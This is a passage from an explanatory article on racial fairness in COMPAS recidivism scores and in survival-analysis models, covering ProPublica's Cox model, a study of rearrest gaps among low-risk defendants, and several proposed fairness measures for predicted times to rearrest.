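On the first day nobody has been rearrested, so each group's false positive rate is the share of the group with the higher-risk label, 70% in one and 30% in the other. Over time, police rearrest people with that label faster than others, and anyone rearrested drops out of the calculation. Between six months and four years, the gap in false positive rates falls from 40 percentage points to 27, but the ratio between them rises from 2.5 to 3.8. The gap in false negative rates widens from 28 points to 34. Whether the disparity grows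 or shrinks therefore depends on which error rate is used and whether the groups are compared by difference or ratio.

### ProPublica's Cox model by race

ProPublica fitted a second version of its Cox model that let the effect of a medium or high score differ by race. A high score was associated with 3.61 times the hazard of a low score among white defendants and 2.99 times among Black defendants. For medium scores, the ratios were 2.32 and 1.95. The racial differences had p-values of 0.057 for high scores and 0.058 for medium scores, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. ProPublica nevertheless concluded that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups". It found no such difference for the violence score.

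Those ratios leave out the difference between the races, which is a coefficient of 0.279 for Black defendants in the same model. The table combines the published coefficients and sets the hazard for low-risk white defendants at 1.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| **Medium** | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| **High** | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

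The hazard ratio between high-risk and low-risk defendants is smaller for Black defendants mainly because the police rearrested low-risk Black defendants more often than low-risk white ones. Among low-risk defendants, the hazard for Black defendants is 1.32 times that for white defendants, with a range of about 1.17 to 1.49 based on the standard error. The hazard is higher for Black defendants in every risk category, so if the score is biased in this model, it understates their risk. ProPublica reported that Black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every category, but it did not draw this conclusion.

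The finding that COMPAS performs differently by race also depends on comparing rearrest rates as ratios. In Barenstein's corrected two-year file, the rearrest rate rises between the low-risk and higher-risk labels from 27% to 55% for Black defendants and from 22% to 49% for white defendants. Measured in percentage points, the label distinguishes reoffenders from non-reoffenders about equally well for both races.

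### The gap among low-risk defendants

Han and colleagues looked at the same difference without assuming that it stays constant over time, and asked how long a study has to run before it shows. Their data also come from ProPublica's files and cover 8,690 Black and white defendants. Follow-up began at each person's first release after the COMPAS assessment and ended at a rearrest, a return to custody without a new offence, or the end of the records around 1 April 2016. The records allowed a median of 27 months of follow-up and a maximum of 39. The police rearrested 2,410 people, and the other 6,280 are censored.

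#### The test

Within each COMPAS category, Han and colleagues compared the two races' survival curves with a log-rank test. Suppose 600 white and 400 Black defendants with low scores are still under observation one day, and the police rearrest five of them. If race made no difference within the category, we would expect three of the five to be white and two Black. The test makes this comparison for every day with a rearrest, adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers, and divides the total by its standard deviation to get a statistic called z.

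In a single test at the 5% level, z has to exceed 1.96 in either direction. If z is checked on hundreds of different days, the probability that it passes 1.96 by chance on at least one of them is much higher than 5%. To allow for this, Han and colleagues randomly shuffled the race labels among the defendants in a category 2,000 times and recorded the largest z on any day in each shuffle. They declared a gap only where the real z was beyond the level that 5% of the shuffles reached. For the low-risk category, this meant a p-value below about 0.0047 on a given day, or a z of about 2.8.

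| | Black defendants | Of these, rearrested | White defendants | Of these, rearrested | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 2,179 | 492 | 2,362 | 409 | 0.0005 |
| **Medium** | 1,538 | 547 | 799 | 252 | 0.41 |
| **High** | 1,416 | 563 | 396 | 147 | 0.66 |

Police rearrested low-risk Black defendants sooner and more often than low-risk white defendants. The p-value for this difference is the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give, and z first passed the threshold 270 days after release. There was no detectable gap in the other two risk categories. In a Cox model that also adjusts for demographic and charge characteristics, the hazard for low-risk Black defendants was 1.25 times that for low-risk white defendants (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.43), close to the 1.32 implied by ProPublica's model without those adjustments.

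#### Checks on the result

"Low" covers scores of 1 to 4, so the gap could arise from racial differences in scores within the category. In ProPublica's sample of 6,172, about 43% of low-risk white defendants had a score of 1, compared with about 27% of low-risk Black defendants. When Han and colleagues compared only people with identical scores and pooled the results, the low-risk gap was still significant (p = 0.033). They conclude that the mix of scores does not explain the gap. The mix probably explains part of the gap, however, because the evidence is much weaker once the scores are matched.

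They also tested whether errors in the scores could have produced the result. They moved a random 10% of low-risk Black defendants into the medium category and a random 10% of medium-risk white defendants into the low one, and repeated this 100 times. The gap was significant every time. But this is a mild test, because removing Black defendants at random leaves the rearrest rate of the rest about the same, and only about 80 white defendants join the 2,362 already in the low-risk category. Based on the counts in the table, adding them would raise the share of low-risk white defendants with a rearrest from 17.3% to 17.8%.

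In the last check, Han and colleagues treated returns to custody as competing events instead of ordinary censoring and compared the cumulative incidence of rearrest by race. In the low-risk category, the share of people rearrested was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Returns to custody did not differ by race in any category. This check is the most convincing of the three because it uses observed rearrests and needs no assumption about what people in custody would have done.

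#### Underprediction for Black defendants

Black defendants with low COMPAS scores were rearrested more often than white defendants with low scores, so the label understated their recorded risk. This is a calibration failure within the low category, like the two-year gap in low-risk labels that Hamilton tested, and Han and colleagues also show when it becomes visible. It is the opposite of the overprediction for Black defendants that ProPublica claimed on the basis of false positive rates. Raising some low-risk Black defendants' scores to close the calibration gap would widen the gap in those rates.

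#### What day 270 means

Han and colleagues call day 270 the "detectability onset", and the name is accurate. It marks when the evidence became strong enough, which could be long after the gap itself began. If the hazard ratio is constant, z grows roughly as

z ≈ ln(hazard ratio) × √(rearrests so far × Black share × white share)

where the shares are of the people at risk. Black defendants are 48% of the low-risk category. With ProPublica's ratio of 1.32, z would reach 2.8 after a little over 400 rearrests, out of the 901 that eventually took place in that category. A gap that had existed since the day of release, and never changed, would therefore also have stayed hidden for months.

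In a county with twice as many defendants, a study would reach 400 rearrests sooner and detect the gap earlier. With half as many defendants, it would have about 450 rearrests by the end of the records and might barely detect the gap. Han and colleagues advise following people well beyond the first half year, because shorter studies lack the statistical power to show such a disparity. That is good advice for a study of this size, but nine months should not become a general rule, since the time needed depends on the number of rearrests.

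With a similar threshold for z, the same formula gives a minimum detectable hazard ratio of about 1.24 for medium scores and 1.29 for high scores, based on the numbers of rearrests in those categories. The ratios in ProPublica's model were 1.11 and 1.09, which this test would usually miss. Finding a significant gap in one category and an insignificant one in another also does not show that the two gaps differ. Direct tests of that difference in ProPublica's model gave the borderline p-values of 0.057 and 0.058. The evidence that the problem is specific to low-risk defendants is therefore only suggestive.

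#### The causal diagram

Han and colleagues go further and draw a conclusion about causes, starting from a diagram of which factors affect which. "Context" (socioeconomic conditions and other circumstances) can affect a defendant's risk category, the time to rearrest and the time to a return to custody. Race is associated with context and can affect the risk category. The risk category can affect the time to rearrest through the court decisions based on it. The diagram has no arrow from race to the time to rearrest because Han and colleagues assume that race itself does not affect how soon someone reoffends.

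On this account, fairness means that changing only how a defendant's race is perceived would not change the survival curve within any risk category. Nobody can run that experiment, but Han and colleagues prove that if context had no direct effect on either time, the curve after such a change would equal the ordinary curve for everyone in the category, whatever their race. The observed curves for Black and white defendants would then match. They differ in the low-risk category, so context must have a direct effect.

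The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the diagram, which assumes there is no other route from race to rearrest. Any gap within a category therefore has to be attributed to context. It is also hard to believe that housing, work and neighbourhood have no effect on rearrest, so we learn little by rejecting that idea. It would be more useful to know which circumstances matter, but the test does not show this.

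One possible explanation is ordinary facts about the defendant. The diagram includes age and criminal record only through the risk category, and combining four scores into one category loses some of the information in them. The adjusted ratio of 1.25 partly addresses this, although the public file has no measure of work, housing or drug use. Policing is another possible explanation. If the police were 25% more likely to catch a low-risk Black defendant than a low-risk white one for each offence, equal offending would produce a ratio of about 1.25. Han and colleagues mention differences in enforcement as a possible contributor.

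Han and colleagues give more attention to unequal access to housing, jobs and social support, and recommend extending support after release to low-risk defendants, who might otherwise get little. They cite a field experiment by Marco Castillo and colleagues in which encouraging people to use such services reduced rearrest, most of all among Black participants. They also cite Leah Jacobs and Jennifer Skeem, who found that living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood increased reoffending among people at relatively low risk but not among those at higher risk. These studies make the recommendation reasonable, but they do not show that missing support caused the gap in Broward. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this with their data.

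### Fairness measures for predicted times

Researchers who build a new survival model, rather than study the scores COMPAS gave, need a way to measure the model's fairness, and can then train it to do well on that measure. The simplest method is to choose a date and apply the yes-or-no fairness criteria at that date. Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues argue in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* (2022) that this works only when the chosen date is also when someone makes the decision, which is generally not the case.

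Other fairness measures use the whole follow-up period. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) sorts them by what is meant to be equal: predictions for similar people, predictions across groups, or accuracy across groups.

#### Equal predicted risk

In *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020) proposed the first fairness measures designed for survival models. They wanted to rank people waiting for places in public care programmes by how soon they would need a nursing home. Data on those people are not public, so the researchers used the Broward file as one of two substitutes.

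Keya and colleagues work with a person's relative hazard, the factor by which the person's characteristics multiply the baseline hazard in a Cox model. Their group measure is

largest difference, over all groups, between the group's average relative hazard and the overall average

A value of zero means that every group has the same average predicted risk, which resembles statistical parity, the requirement that groups be detained at equal rates. An "intersectional" version takes the ratio between the highest and lowest averages among subgroups such as Black women and white men. An individual version penalises the model when two people's predicted hazards differ by more than the people themselves do on a chosen similarity scale. This version does not resemble any of the group criteria in the COMPAS dispute.

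To train a fairer model, Keya and colleagues added the measure, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity that the Cox method minimises. A larger weight gives more equal predictions and usually a worse ranking. They chose the fairest model that kept at least 95% of the standard model's concordance on cases set aside for tuning. The results for Broward are below, with the intersectional measure converted into a ratio.

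| | Standard Cox | Individual | Group | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concordance** | 66.5% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| **Group measure, by race** | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Highest ÷ lowest average hazard, by race and sex** | 2.95 | 2.07 | 1.27 | 1.11 |

The group model removes most of the difference in predicted risk between the races and lowers concordance by only 0.7 percentage points. Two other accuracy measures improved slightly. The estimates come from one random division of the data, so a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The individual and intersectional models lower concordance by 3.1 and 2.0 points.

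The main objection to these measures is that they do not use observed outcomes. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of a medical model judged by age. The group measure would require equal predicted risk for old and young patients, although age often predicts illness very well. In Broward, where the police rearrested a larger share of Black defendants, a model with equal average hazards would understate recorded risk for one group or overstate it for the other. Someone who attributes the difference to unequal policing might want such a model, but the measure provides no evidence for that explanation. Hu and Chen mention a later version, by Md Mahmudur Rahman and Sanjay Purushotham, that takes actual outcomes into account.

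The group measure also leaves out time. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to survival curves. It takes the largest difference at each date between a group's predicted survival and that of the whole population, then averages these differences over the follow-up period. This average can be small even when the gap is large at the date that matters. For example, a gap of 10 percentage points during the first six months and none for the next eighteen averages only 2.5 points over two years.

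#### Equal ranking accuracy

Zhang and Weiss object that Keya and colleagues leave out the information in censored cases, and instead compare the model's accuracy across groups. For each group, they take all comparable pairs of people with at least one member from that group and find the share that the model orders correctly. "Concordance imparity" is the difference between the highest and lowest shares. It resembles Northpointe's accuracy equity, but uses concordance instead of the AUC.

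They also define "fair calibration", the counterpart of calibration within groups. For a chosen date, they sort each group's predicted survival probabilities into tenths and compare the predictions in each tenth with its Kaplan-Meier estimate. A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant mismatch in any group. It can also pass if its predictions are wrong by similar amounts in every group, so a badly calibrated model may still count as fairly calibrated.

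Zhang and Weiss built their measure into a random survival forest. Each tree repeatedly splits people into two sets, usually choosing the split that makes the sets' survival curves differ most by the log-rank test. Their version also favors splits with low concordance imparity. They report the following results for Broward.

| | Standard forest | With the fairness term |
|---|---|---|
| **Concordance, Black defendants** | 54.8% | 68.9% |
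| **Concordance, other defendants** | 80.1% | 78.5% |
| **Concordance, everyone** | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| **Concordance imparity** | 25.3 points | 9.6 points |

These figures, which show no overall loss of concordance from fairness and a loss of only 1.6 points for other defendants, are hard to accept. A pair of one Black defendant and one other defendant counts once for each group, so it cannot create a gap between them. The whole 25-point gap would have to come from pairs within the same group, which make up about half of each group's pairs. Within those pairs, the standard forest would have to rank other defendants about 50 points better than Black defendants, which means almost perfectly for other defendants and no better than chance for Black defendants. For COMPAS itself, ProPublica found almost no difference in concordance between the races.

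The overall figure is also inconsistent with Zhang and Weiss's definition, under which it should be an average of the two group figures, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. About half of the people in the file are Black, so the overall figure should be around 67%.

Other research adds to the doubt. Zhang and Weiss report a concordance imparity of 17.5 points between women and men for a standard Cox model on a well-known set of hospital patients. In *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, Hu and Chen (2022) used the same measure and type of model on nearly the same patients and found 1.4 points. Concordance imparity may be a useful measure, but Zhang and Weiss's results are not good evidence that a fairness term can improve predictions of rearrest without a trade-off.

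Sonabend and colleagues provide better evidence that such measures can detect a problem. In 29 survival datasets, they scrambled the information about a growing share of one group, from 0% to 90% of its members, so that a model could no longer predict well for those members. They estimated by regression that the gap in concordance between the groups grew from about 2 points to about 14. Only one of their two calibration measures detected the damage. They warn that concordance alone is incomplete because it ignores calibration.

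#### Training for the worst-off

The methods described so far usually require someone to name the groups in advance. Hu and Chen avoid this by training a model to reduce the average error for whichever subgroup currently has the highest. The designer sets only a minimum subgroup size. If the minimum is 10%, the training is meant to keep the average error low in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including combinations nobody specified, such as young Black women.

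A known result avoids the need to check every possible subgroup, which would be impossible. The computer finds an error threshold, ignores everyone whose error is below it, and adjusts the model to reduce the larger errors. It then recalculates the threshold and repeats the process. This is harder with the Cox model, because one person's error depends on everyone else still at risk when that person is rearrested. Hu and Chen therefore split the training data in two and calculate the errors in one half by comparison with people in the other half. They also tried ignoring this dependence, which worked about as well.

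Among fairness criteria for yes-or-no predictions, the closest match is again accuracy equity, extended to unnamed groups. Hu and Chen tested the method on three medical datasets. The table gives the 2022 results for the version without the split.

| | Concordance, standard Cox | Concordance, worst-off training | Imparity, standard Cox | Imparity, worst-off training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blood-test study, by age** | 80.3% | 79.6% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
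| **Hospital patients, by sex** | 60.3% | 57.3% | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| **Breast cancer patients, by race** | 74.1% | 72.8% | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

The fairer models lose between 0.7 and 2.9 points of concordance to reduce gaps that were never larger than 1.4 points. For the hospital patients, the model lost 2.9 points to narrow a gap by one point. A designer might still accept this loss to protect an unnamed subgroup with much larger errors, but the table contains no evidence of one. A smaller minimum size generally made the models fairer and less accurate, so Hu and Chen let the user choose the balance.

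None of the three datasets concerns crime, so it is unknown how much rearrest predictions would worsen. The gain in Broward would probably be small by this measure, because COMPAS already ranks Black and white defendants about equally well.

#### Comparisons across groups

Equal ranking within each race says nothing about how a model ranks a Black defendant against a white one. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, separate the two with a "group-conditional concordance index". For groups a and b it is

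the probability that the person from a has the higher score, given that the person from a has the event sooner than the person from b

With two groups, concordance can be calculated separately for four kinds of pair: one within each group, and two kinds of mixed pair, depending on which group's member has the event first. The ordinary concordance index is a weighted average of these four values, so a good overall figure can hide a poor value for one kind of pair, especially if that kind is rare.

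Wang and colleagues calculated the four values for a Cox model that predicts strokes over ten years. The model correctly ordered 71.8% of pairs of Black patients and 75.4% of pairs of white patients. In mixed pairs, it was right 83.5% of the time when the Black patient had the stroke first and 62.2% when the white patient did. Comparing concordance only within each race would have shown a gap of 3.6 percentage points and missed the 21.3-point gap in mixed pairs.

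Like ProPublica's error-rate balance, the measure compares people according to what happened to them. The connection is exact when the label has two values, ties count as half, and the comparison is between people rearrested by a fixed date and people who were not. The value for groups a and b is then the average of the share of rearrested people in a who had the higher-risk label and the share of people in b without a rearrest who had the low-risk label. ProPublica's two-year counts give these values for Broward.

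| | Without a rearrest: Black | Without a rearrest: white |
|---|---|---|
| **With a rearrest: Black** | 64% | 74% |
| **With a rearrest: white** | 54% | 64% |

In pairs of defendants of the same race, the label is right 64% of the time. In mixed pairs, it is right 74% of the time when the Black defendant was rearrested and 54% when the white defendant was. The 21-point difference is exactly the average of ProPublica's gaps in false positive and false negative rates, so for Broward the new measure restates the 2016 finding in terms of ranking. It is also ambiguous in the same way, since groups A and B would have values of 85% and 51% at two years even though their labels mean the same thing.

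Wang and colleagues show how such a gap can arise. If a model adds the same amount to the score of everyone in one group, the ranking within that group stays the same. But in pairs with one person from each group, the model becomes more accurate when the member of that group has the event first and less accurate when the other person does. In a study of deaths among older people in Minnesota, a Cox model that included sex ranked 80% of mixed-sex pairs correctly when the man died first and 43% when the woman did. Without sex in the model, the figures were 64% and 63%, and accuracy within each sex hardly changed.

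Wang and colleagues then altered two blood measurements for every woman so that they indirectly revealed a patient's sex. The model that did not use sex as an input now had a gap of 31 points. Brennan described the same problem with COMPAS items that correlate with race.

Checking a model with the index does not reduce its accuracy, but training a model to equalise the index's values may. Wang and colleagues warn that the easiest way to close a gap is to make the better comparisons worse. For COMPAS, a designer could make the two mixed values about equal by subtracting a constant from every Black defendant's score. Concordance within each race would stay the same, but the scores would understate Black defendants' recorded risk by more than they already do.
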